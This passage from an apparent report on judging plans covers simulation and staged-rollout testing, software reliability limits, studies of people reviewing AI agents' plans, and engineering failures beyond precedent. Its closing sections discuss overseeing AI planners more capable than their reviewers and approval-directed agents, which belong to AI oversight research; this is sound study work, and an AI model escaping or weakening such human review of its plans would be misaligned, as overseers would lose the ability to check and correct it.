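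Physical tests are also slow. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues drove a self-driving Lincoln on a closed track in California. About eight people spent half a day setting up the scenario and another half day on around 25 runs, or more than two and a half person-hours per run. A pulley drew a dummy pedestrian across the road, and someone had to start it by hand after a countdown because the equipment could not start it automatically. The dummy followed a programmed path, whereas a real pedestrian might have seen the car and stepped back.

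Repeating a test could change the result. In one test case, the car hit the dummy on the first run, but on the fourth run their centres stayed more than six metres apart. A team that ran the test only once might have missed the collision.

### Simulation

A simulation calculates the consequences of a model, so it can expose unexpected interactions, but only between parts that the modellers included. The simulated tank overflows if they include its sensor's 30-second delay, but without the delay, a million simulated fillings will all end safely. More runs reduce the random error but don't correct the omission. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had this weakness because they left out the alarms.

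Developers of self-driving cars rely heavily on simulation because road testing alone is impractical. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, and a software change can require new evidence. But a simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world gives false confidence, and one with unrealistic flaws leads engineers to look for faults that the car does not have. Different simulators can also give different results for the same driving system. Of the 235 studies they reviewed on the gap between simulation and reality, 76% tried to reduce it. Only 61 measured more than one of sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Developers can therefore make simulated camera images more realistic without learning whether the real car would brake where the simulated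 car does.

Fremont and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and track testing for one scenario, in which a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates. They built a detailed digital copy of the test track and varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers then chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track.

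| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulation was a good guide to where to look for unsafe cases. If the researchers had picked seven of the simulated cases at random, they would have had only about a 13% chance of including any unsafe ones.

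The simulation was less reliable as proof of safety. Of the 15 runs of cases that were supposedly safe, 14 were safe (93.3%). In the other run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation. With so few runs, the true share of unsafe ones could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%, and the runs came from only five cases.

The researchers also repeated four track runs in the simulator, using the timings they had recorded on the track. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly represent a slight uphill slope. Other possible causes were errors in the car's position, less detailed laser data in the simulator, and different computers. The researchers concluded that their simulation was not accurate enough to guarantee the safety of the real car. The driving software dated from January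 2019, so the percentages are weak evidence about current cars.

### How much a small first stage can reveal

A staged rollout tests a new version on real users. Software engineers often call the first stage a *canary*. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the usual method. Engineers send a small share of the traffic to the new version, compare its errors with those of the old version, and withdraw it if the difference is too large. If the new version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, it adds 1 percentage point to the overall error rate.

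Staged rollout catches faults that tests miss because no test environment is identical to the real one. It also delays releases. Google points out that a company that releases software every day cannot try out each version for a week if it tries only one at a time. Engineers must also decide how much worse than the old version the new one may be. If they are too strict, they get false alarms and may start ignoring them.

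A small first stage is good at revealing common faults and poor at revealing rare ones. If a fault strikes each use with probability $p$, independently, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ uses is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a fault that strikes once in 10,000 uses, this gives:

| Uses in the first stage | Chance that the fault appears |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

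Engineers can also use the formula to work out how much a trial without failures has shown. They look for the failure rate at which such a trial would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the limit is about 1 in 333, so the trial is still compatible with a fault 30 times as common as 1 in 10,000.

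The rule is best known in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* applies the same reasoning to surgeons' claims that an operation was safe because none of their patients had died. Reaching 99% confidence requires a longer trial, because the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. That figure comes from the more general calculation that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small trials.

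The rule assumes that somebody recognises every failure. Suppose one use in 1,000 already fails for unrelated reasons, and the new version adds one failure in 10,000. In 30,000 uses, engineers should expect 33 failures instead of 30, but the count typically varies by about five either way by chance. They would need about 400,000 uses before the 40 or so extra failures were twice the normal variation.

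In October 2018, a Windows update deleted some users' files. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) put reports of data loss at 1 in 10,000 installations, though the true rate may have been higher, since some people may not have reported a loss. Microsoft paused the rollout after two days, while few people had the update. But according to BetaNews' *Microsoft fixes Windows 10 October 2018 Update data deletion issues*, members of Microsoft's testing programme had raised the problem earlier, so the trial had exposed the fault and Microsoft released the update anyway.

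### Why testing cannot prove a one-in-a-billion risk

Designers of aircraft controls and other life-critical systems may have to show that their software has only a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check this by testing. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in about $10^{10}$ hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. To show with 95% confidence that the software meets the target, engineers would need about $3\times10^{10}$ hours without a failure, according to the rule of three, or 3.4 million years on one copy.

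Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two ways around the problem. One is to correct faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input had fallen from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

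Another approach is to have three teams write separate versions of the program and use the output most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Programmers working separately can make the same mistake. Proving that versions almost never fail together would take as much testing as proving that a single version almost never fails.

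The argument is weaker for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can check each one in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 1.3 years. But flight controls process ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood agrees in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" claims. NASA concluded that life-critical systems therefore require formal methods, which use mathematics to check a program against its specification. But if the specification omits something, the proof can omit it too, as Bentley's proof of binary search may have done. Butler and Finelli also concede that no experiment can establish whether formal methods or separate versions work better at such low failure rates.

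### When the first stage misleads

Even a large first stage can give the wrong answer in several situations:

- **The harm comes late.** A program that gradually uses up 1% of a server's memory each day will run normally in a week's trial and crash after 100 days.
- **The effect needs scale.** On Christmas Eve 2011, people following Santa Claus on a tracking website sent Google's satellite image service 25 times its normal peak traffic, according to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*. A trial with 5% of ordinary traffic could not show whether the service would cope, just as a small group of walkers would not have set the Millennium Bridge swaying.
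- **The trigger is not yet active.** Knight Capital and Google Cloud both installed faulty combinations in stages and saw nothing wrong until a particular order or policy arrived.
- **The first users are not typical.** The Windows update initially went only to people who had clicked "check for updates", and their computers may have differed from everybody else's.
- **The first step is irreversible.** Microsoft could withdraw the update, but that did not restore anyone's files. Similarly, a general who lands 5% of an invasion force as a trial has already warned the enemy.

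Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries their traffic, had an outage on 5 December 2025 that shows how hard it is to find an inactive trigger. Its engineers were gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall examines, to guard against a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the increase, and no customer depended on it, so the engineers switched it off through a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

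Cloudflare (2025) reported that using a kill switch on a rule that runs another set of rules exposed a programming error that had been in its software for many years. Engineers had used the switch before, but never on this type of rule. The software skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read a result that did not exist. For about 25 minutes, the failure affected customers accounting for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

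Years of releases had not exposed the error because nobody had used the switch in that way. The error affected only websites that were on an older version of the software and also used a particular set of rules. Switching off the tool on a few servers first would probably have revealed it at once, provided that those servers handled some of these websites. But a kill switch is for emergencies, and using it slowly may let the original problem do more damage.

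### What operators report

Most of the published evidence on staged rollout comes from companies describing their own systems. Google says that new software or settings trigger most of its incidents, so changes are worth watching closely. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice. Waze had no comparison group, so the estimate depends on its own judgement of which incidents a canary would have caught.

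Other figures measure only how much companies use the method. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases, and over 95% of those in its most critical services. They expect canaries to become more important as AI writes more code. Meta's *Trust But Canary* (2026) also argues that faster programming increases the need for safeguards.

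After its outages, Cloudflare extended staged rollout from software to most of its internal settings. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, its systems now monitor each change as it spreads and automatically reverse it if problems appear. For one service, it made more than 50 staged deployments in a week, starting with free customers. This limits the commercial damage from a bad release, but free customers may not use the features that large companies pay for.

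Instead of waiting for a rare failure, engineers can cause it deliberately to see whether the rest of the system handles it. This is called *fault injection*. Netflix, for example, built a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off some of the company's servers at random. In the tank example, the float switch is needed to prevent an overflow only when the normal controls fail, about once in 500 fillings, or every 50 days. An engineer can test the switch in one filling by holding the sensor at "low".

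Fault injection, like FMEA, covers only the faults that someone chooses. An engineer who jams only the sensor will see the switch work, but will not learn what happens when a deposit jams both. Injecting a fault into a live system can also harm users, so engineers need a way to stop the experiment.

Staff can also practise for failures. In April 2026, more than 200 people at Cloudflare took part in a drill on the emergency procedures for reaching its systems when the normal tools are unavailable. The company had found that an outage of its own network could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to repair it.

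### Which faults each method finds

Reviewers can find a fault if somebody can recognise it in the documents, however rarely it would occur. A trial can expose a fault that nobody has imagined, but only if it occurs often enough. The two methods therefore suit different faults:

| | Common in use | Rare in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognisable in the documents** | Either can find it, but review is usually cheaper | Review is better, as with the Therac-25 counter that returned to zero |
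| **Absent from the documents** | A trial is better, as with the tank's sticky deposit | Both will probably miss it |

For rare faults that are absent from the documents, an independent safeguard like the Therac-20's interlock circuits may be the best protection.

The error behind Cloudflare's December outage was recognisable but rare. Cloudflare says that its new coding rules, which AI reviewers now enforce, would have blocked the code behind both that outage and a similar one in November. This is plausible because both programs assumed that their inputs would always be valid, a mistake that can be seen by reading the code. But Cloudflare wrote the rules after learning which mistakes had caused the outages, so the claim does not show how many unfamiliar errors its reviewers would catch.

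If a trial could itself cause a disaster, review has to come first. When a machine has a fault that appears once in 1,000 uses, engineers who test it by running it will wait an average of 1,000 uses for the first failure. Finding the fault this way does little harm if the failure crashes one phone, but is disastrous if it melts a reactor. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly object to testing self-driving cars on public roads because it exposes other people to the failures that developers are trying to find.

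Before allowing a trial, reviewers have to judge the worst it could do, whether someone could stop it in time, and whether the harm could spread beyond the people and equipment taking part. They do not have to show that the whole product is safe. Fremont and colleagues reduced the danger by starting in simulation and then using a dummy pedestrian on a closed track with a speed limit below 30 miles an hour. Nobody was hurt when their car failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and drove into it.

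## How well people and models judge plans written by AI

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools such as a booking system or a code editor. Many agents now show the user a plan before they act. The user edits or approves the steps, and the agent carries them out, sometimes asking again before each action. An ordinary user therefore does the job of a design reviewer without a review board's time or training.

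### Approving a plan for an everyday task

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. Its plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. The researchers varied whether people could edit the plan, and whether they could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome.

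The table compares 63 people who could do neither, and so could only watch, with 60 who could do both. The "judged correctly" column covers the first group.

| Task | Agent's plan | Judged the plan correctly | Right result, watching only | Right result, with editing and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 21% | 78% | 75% |
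| Book a television repair | Flawed | 10% | 44% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, the people who could only watch judged 51% of the plans correctly. Someone who trusted all six plans without reading them would have scored 50%.

This measure is a little harsh because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The credit card plan led to the right result 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is better evidence of misplaced trust, because it never worked unless somebody changed it, yet 89% of the watchers trusted it. The plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent performs only one action per step, so the agent left out an exchange. The tutorial explained the format, yet most people who could edit the plan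 did not split the step. One participant wrote that they mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

Editing also damaged some good plans. The agent got the right result on the alarm task about 78% of the time when people could edit the plan, compared with about 92% when they couldn't. Across all six tasks, editing slightly but significantly lowered the average quality of the plans.

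The plan for the trip to Japan included a step to choose an itinerary, and the agent usually chose one that did not match the request. Nobody could have found this error in the plan. People who could check each action did better, but they still got the right result only about 23% of the time because many approved the wrong itinerary. Across the experiment, the agent produced the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a high-quality plan. Nearly all of these failures came from a wrong detail, such as an incorrect value in a booking, or from an action the system could not perform.

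He et al. conclude that checking the actions helped more consistently than editing the plan, although the improvement was significant only for the trip task. They suggest showing the agent's intended action beside each step, or letting the user see a simulated run before approving anything.

A newer model would probably write better plans and carry them out with fewer mistakes, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. People are less likely to have become better at noticing flawed plans. But the participants were spending imaginary money and earned only five pence extra for each good plan or correct result, so they might read more carefully if an agent were using their own bank account.

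### A puzzle that people can check completely

People did better in an experiment where they could check every step against fixed rules. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Their task was almost entirely verification, because whether a plan works depends only on the starting position, the goal and the rules of the puzzle.

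Each person judged two plans from each of four planners. A conventional search program produced only correct plans, while half of the plans from the planners based on GPT-4o were correct.

| Planner | Decisions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Conventional search program | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 76% |
| GPT-4o with an explanation | 88% |
| GPT-4o with a chance to have the plan rewritten | 69% |

Half of GPT-4o's plans were wrong, so accepting every plan would have scored 50%. That makes 76% much better than the watchers' result in the everyday tasks. The complete description is a plausible reason for the difference, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

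The explanations raised accuracy significantly because they gave people the answer. The researchers had written each one to state whether the plan was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Even so, people made the wrong decision about one time in eight. A real reviewer has no such explanation, and a model's own explanation of why its plan works could contain the same mistake as the plan.

In the rewriting condition, people chose a line from which GPT-4o should start again, then decided whether to accept the new plan. This plan came from the same model and was no more certain to be correct. People were less accurate than with the ordinary GPT-4o planner but rated their trust higher (4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85). Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 30 people, but the results fit those from the everyday tasks, where being able to change a plan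 did not make people better judges of it.

### Questions that make people stop and think

One way to make people review a plan more carefully before approving it is to require them to answer a question about it before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. The researchers had planted a wrong step in one plan, removed a necessary step from another and added irrelevant steps to a third. Each draft followed its plan, including any errors.

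The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

- One group answered a question about assumptions. They picked a step and said what the AI must have taken for granted, choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
- Another answered a what-if question. They picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third answered both questions.
- The last simply clicked "Proceed".

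The what-if question resembles a premortem, although it does not ask people to imagine that the whole plan has failed. People accepted flawed work most often after answering the what-if question and least often after considering assumptions. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant but small. Neither group differed significantly from people who had no question, so the experiment does not establish that either question helps.

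The published analysis also contains a contradiction. In the simple averages, the question about assumptions was associated with more accurate feedback than no question, and people did worse on the tasks with planted errors. Both results reversed when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks. The reversals would make sense if right and wrong answers had been swapped in the adjusted analysis. In that case, the analysis would be good evidence for the question, with less than half the odds of a wrong judgement. But this is a guess, and the benefit will remain uncertain until someone rechecks the data or repeats the experiment.

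The researchers also watched 12 other people work and interviewed them. Only four began by reading the plan. Five went straight to the draft, and three used the plan mainly for reference. Both questions led people to return to steps they had skipped, and often to the source material, which is a practical advantage because people can't find flaws in a plan they haven't read.

People's helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to whether the questions helped them catch errors. People who answered both questions gave them higher ratings than people who answered only one, but they were not significantly better at catching errors than people who were given no question.

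GPT-4o wrote the lists of possible assumptions. Such a list directs reviewers' attention to the items on it, as the rows of an FMEA do, and a model that overlooked an assumption when writing the plan may well leave it off the list too. The planted errors could also all be recognised from the text, so the experiment cannot show whether such questions help people foresee failures that depend on something outside the plan.

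### Whether the agent follows the plan

A user's approval of a plan matters little if the agent then ignores the plan. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) tested whether recent models follow the plans they are given, using tasks such as customer service for a shop and an airline. Each task had two useful things to look up, such as two of a customer's orders, and the agent could safely start with either. The researchers wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which item to look up first, and also ran each task without a plan.

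On the shop tasks, the model gpt-5.6-luna chose item A in 91% of runs when the plan put A first, and in less than 1% when the plan put B first. It was following the plan closely. But it also chose A in 85% of runs with no plan at all. Somebody who tested the agent only by deleting the A-first plan would see a change of 6 percentage points and might conclude that the agent hardly responds to plans. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap. The full effect of switching plans is the sum of two changes:

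$$\underbrace{90.6}_{\text{A-first to B-first}}=\underbrace{6.0}_{\text{A-first to no plan}}+\underbrace{84.6}_{\text{no plan to B-first}}$$

Without a plan, the model's choice depended heavily on the sequence of the records. In another set of shop tasks, the same model picked the order at the top of the customer's list in 97% of runs, but never picked that order when the researchers reversed the list. An explicit instruction almost completely overrode the effect of the list's sequence, in either direction.

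This is partly reassuring for a reviewer, because editing the plan can change what the agent does. But details the plan leaves open may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of a list, which a reviewer would normally not see. If the order of two steps matters, the plan should specify it.

Following the plan did not reliably lead to success. Li and colleagues tested three models on 40 complete tasks. Each model attempted each task three times with the A-first plan, three times with the B-first plan and three times without a plan, for 1,080 runs. The table gives some of the results. "Control" is how many percentage points more often the agent chose A under the A-first plan than under the B-first plan. AgentDojo is a set of tasks involving travel, email, messaging and banking.

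| Tasks and model | Control | Success without a plan | Success, A-first plan | Success, B-first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, gpt-5.6-luna | 93.3 | 80.0% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| Airline, gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-5.4-mini | 83.3 | 75.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| AgentDojo, gemini-3.8-flash | 33.3 | 100.0% | 86.1% | 80.6% |

Across all the combinations, the success rate with a plan was between 19.4 percentage points lower and 8.3 points higher than without one. For the shop and the airline, every confidence interval included or touched zero. With only 15 shop tasks and 13 airline tasks, plans could still have a useful benefit or do real harm. The largest drop, on AgentDojo, was seven more failures in 36 runs, which covered only 12 tasks in four fixed simulated settings.

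The experiment shows that an agent following a plan is poor evidence that the plan is good. The airline agent followed its instructions about what to look up first every time and still failed about two thirds of its tasks. This doesn't mean plans are useless. These plans differed only in which of two harmless lookups came first, which was unlikely to affect the outcome much. A plan that left out an identity check or included a refund for the wrong order could matter far more.

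### Research ideas before and after a hundred hours of work

A research plan may take months to carry out, and nobody knows beforehand whether it will work. Reviewers' judgement is therefore more valuable, and harder to check, than it is for a task an agent can finish in minutes, such as booking a flight. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) checked reviewers' judgement by having researchers carry out the plans.

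In an earlier study, experts had scored research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, and the AI was an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out an idea randomly assigned from topics they had chosen. Nineteen received an idea written by a person, and 24 received one written by the AI. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers. A panel of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

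| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas started with significantly higher scores than the human ideas on all four measures, and their scores then fell significantly more. They ended with lower scores, but that difference could easily be due to chance. It is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. When each project's reviews are averaged, the difference is no longer significant.

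Before the ideas were carried out, the experts predicted the effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly on average but overrated the AI ideas by nearly two points. They were much worse at predicting which individual ideas would do well. Scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to do somewhat worse.

The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the work was done, many assumed the method would succeed. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said the quality of the paper would depend entirely on the experiments. Once there were results, reviewers noticed that a method barely improved on a simple alternative, that the researchers had compared it only with weak competitors, or that it needed too much computing. A careful reader could have raised some of these objections from the proposal,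 but few reviewers did.

Researchers also dropped a planned human evaluation from six of the AI ideas when they carried them out, but from none of the human ideas. One of the six proposed having native speakers judge the output, which a reviewer of the proposal singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judgement. Excluding the six ideas did not remove the gap.

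The people carrying out human ideas worked about 19 hours longer on average, which may have helped their results. But reviewers rated the two groups' code equal in quality and found both groups about equally faithful to the original ideas. The study covers one narrow kind of research and an AI from 2024, so the size of the gap may differ for newer models.

### Models that predict which ideas will work

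*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models can predict research results. Each model received two competing ideas with the same goal and had to pick the one that had performed better on a set of standard tests. General-purpose models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers.

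Models judge research ideas better when trained to do so. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to compare ideas predict the winner at least as well as much larger general-purpose models. Their training data came from public rankings of published language-processing methods. The paper does not show that using these predictions to choose ideas leads to better research.

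Picking the better of two ideas is also easier than approving one. A model could pick the right idea every time and still be unable to tell when neither is worth carrying out. Ideas in public rankings have usually worked well enough to be published, so training data drawn from them contains few complete failures. Accident reports have the opposite problem, since they contain hardly any successes.

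### A cheap judge and an expensive test

Engineering has a similar problem, because a search program can propose designs much faster than anyone can test them. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), AI agents and conventional search programs designed aircraft wings. They could use a learned model to estimate a wing's performance in about a second. They could also request up to 32 full airflow simulations, each using about 30 hours of processor time.

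Of 6,629 requests for a full simulation, 4,009 (60%) produced no usable score. In most of these cases, the software could not divide the space around the wing into the small cells it needs for the calculation. Such a wing might still fly well. The fast model often predicted excellent performance for designs that the simulator could not handle, because its training data included only successful simulations.

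Yang and colleagues also trained programs to predict which wings would fail. Each program's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5. The programs scored 0.65 to 0.71 on wings like those in their training data. On wings that the search programs proposed, they scored 0.41 to 0.75, so some of those scores were worse than guessing.

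A judge can become less trustworthy in this way even if its own error rates stay the same. Suppose it approves 90% of sound designs and 10% of unsound ones. If half the proposals are sound, 90% of the approved designs are sound. If a search moves into unfamiliar designs of which only 5% are sound, the share falls to

$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1}\approx32\%.$$

Two thirds of the designs the judge approves are now unsound, even though the judge has not changed. A company that measured the judge's accuracy on ordinary designs would not notice until it tested the new designs.

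The wing experiments also included agents that reviewed their own plans. Before choosing a wing to test, four copies of the model each proposed a two-step plan, and another call to the model estimated which plan would give the best result. After four simulations, this method did not consistently produce better wings than an agent that worked however it chose. Writing down lessons after each test did not consistently help either. With only ten runs of each method on each task, the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. Ten valid designs in ten runs could come from a method with a true success rate of 69%.

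## Plans without precedent from planners more capable than their reviewers

Reviewers usually judge a plan by comparing it with earlier ones, and much of their evidence comes from past failures. Building codes list loads that have brought down structures, and checklists name errors people have already made. A safety factor, the ratio of a part's strength to its expected load, allows for errors about as large as those engineers have met before. Reviewers can also estimate how likely a new project is to fail from a reference class of similar past projects.

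An estimate of a plan's chance of failure based on past cases depends on which class of cases is used. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 bridges of some type have fallen, including one of the five that set a record for length. A new record-breaking bridge then has a 0.2% chance of falling if it is compared with all bridges of its type and a 20% chance if it is compared only with the record-setters, and five bridges are too few for a reliable estimate. A plan unlike any earlier one belongs only to very broad classes, such as "first attempts". An AI system that plans better than its reviewers could produce many such plans, since part of its advantage would come from finding options people have never tried.

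### Bridges one step beyond experience

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of how familiar designs come to fail. They examined 143 accidents, according to Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*. Henry Petroski, an engineer who popularised their work, describes the four main cases in American Scientist (2004):

| Bridge | Collapse | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
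| Dee, England | 1847 | Engineers had joined short iron beams into a span of nearly 100 feet |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | The designer had allowed for perhaps a fifth of the wind that blew that night |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | The main span was to be almost 100 feet longer than any before it |
| Tacoma Narrows, US | 1940 | The narrow, slender deck was unstable in a 42-mile-an-hour wind |

The government inspector who passed the Dee Bridge disliked its type of construction, but he virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed successful.

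Sibly and Walker concluded that the engineers had provided the strength that accepted methods required. But as the engineers extended the design, they introduced "a new type of behaviour" that the methods did not cover, and by then the profession had forgotten the methods' limits.

A little arithmetic shows why earlier successes give no warning. Suppose the calculated load always uses half of a beam's strength, while an effect that everyone neglects uses 3% of the strength of a 30-foot beam and grows with the cube of the length. In a 75-foot beam it uses

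$$3\%\times\left(\frac{75}{30}\right)^3\approx47\%,$$

and the bridge stands. At 80 feet it uses 57%, and the bridge falls. A reviewer who counted the surviving bridges would have grown more confident with each one.

The collapses came about 30 years apart, which Sibly and Walker thought might reflect a failure to pass knowledge from one generation of engineers to the next. They admitted that it might also be coincidence, and anyone choosing a few cases from 143 accidents has a good chance of finding a regular interval. Petroski used the pattern to predict that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail around 2000, as the Geophysical Institute reported at the time. By 2004 none had, so he counted two swaying footbridges instead, the Millennium Bridge in London and the Passerelle Solferino in Paris. He later told Discover that the 2007 collapse of a bridge in Minneapolis "might still be in the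 range", and a prediction this flexible is almost impossible to refute.

The explanation is more convincing than the timing. It fits the Tay Bridge poorly, since none of that bridge's spans went beyond what engineers of the time had experience with, but it fits the footbridges better. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC 2006) also blames the swaying of the Millennium Bridge on basic assumptions that nobody had re-examined. In Paris, testers had 150 people dance on the Solferino bridge before it opened, but it still swayed on the first day.

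The Forth Bridge in Scotland was a greater departure from experience than any of these, but it stood. Its engineers knew the public had lost confidence after the Tay Bridge disaster, so they made their unfamiliar cantilever design massive. The Quebec Bridge, which followed its example, collapsed. Reviewing an obviously strange plan may therefore be safer than reviewing one that looks like a small extension of something familiar, because reviewers are less likely to rely on a precedent that no longer applies.

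### A circuit that its diagram does not explain

Some designs are so strange that even a complete diagram does little to explain them. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a chip whose connections a computer can change. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this was impossible because the circuit had no clock and its cells responded in a few billionths of a second.

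The computer started with 50 random configurations of 100 cells. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the output. High-scoring configurations were more likely to become parents of the next 50. The computer also made random changes to the new configurations. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors. The experiment took two to three weeks.

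Thompson then held cells' outputs at constant values and checked whether performance dropped. He found that the circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, so according to the diagram they could not affect it. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A reviewer who deleted these apparently unused cells would have damaged the circuit, whereas deleting unused code at Knight Capital would have prevented a disaster.

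The diagram also left out the temperature. During the experiment, the chip stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C. When Thompson warmed it to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. When he moved the best configuration to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations to restore perfect performance.

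Human designers avoid such surprises by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts interact. This leaves some of the chip's capabilities unused, but it lets other people check the design. Thompson proposed instead to score every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages. His tests would cover more conditions, but somebody would still have to think of which conditions to vary.

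Reviewers can sometimes approve a design without understanding it. In a 2005 paper that *ECLIPSE* (2026) cites, Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden described using evolutionary search to design an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission. Reviewers can learn little from the shape of such an antenna, but engineers can build one and measure its signal in every direction before launch. This works because an antenna has a few measurable functions and a test chamber can reproduce the conditions that matter most. Reviewers cannot test a plan to reorganise a hospital or an economy this way.

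### Agents that act as an overseer would approve

Another approach is to restrict the planner to plans that its reviewers can understand. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed agents that would estimate how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and take the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, such an agent would play the moves its overseer considers good, even if it could find better ones.

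The overseer has to choose the ratings carefully. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse under its car, and the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates the detour 0.995, because it adds only a few minutes, the agent takes the detour.

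The main drawback is that the agent has no more foresight than its overseer. According to an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, users would have to be roughly the intellectual peers of such systems, but other AI systems would probably help them.

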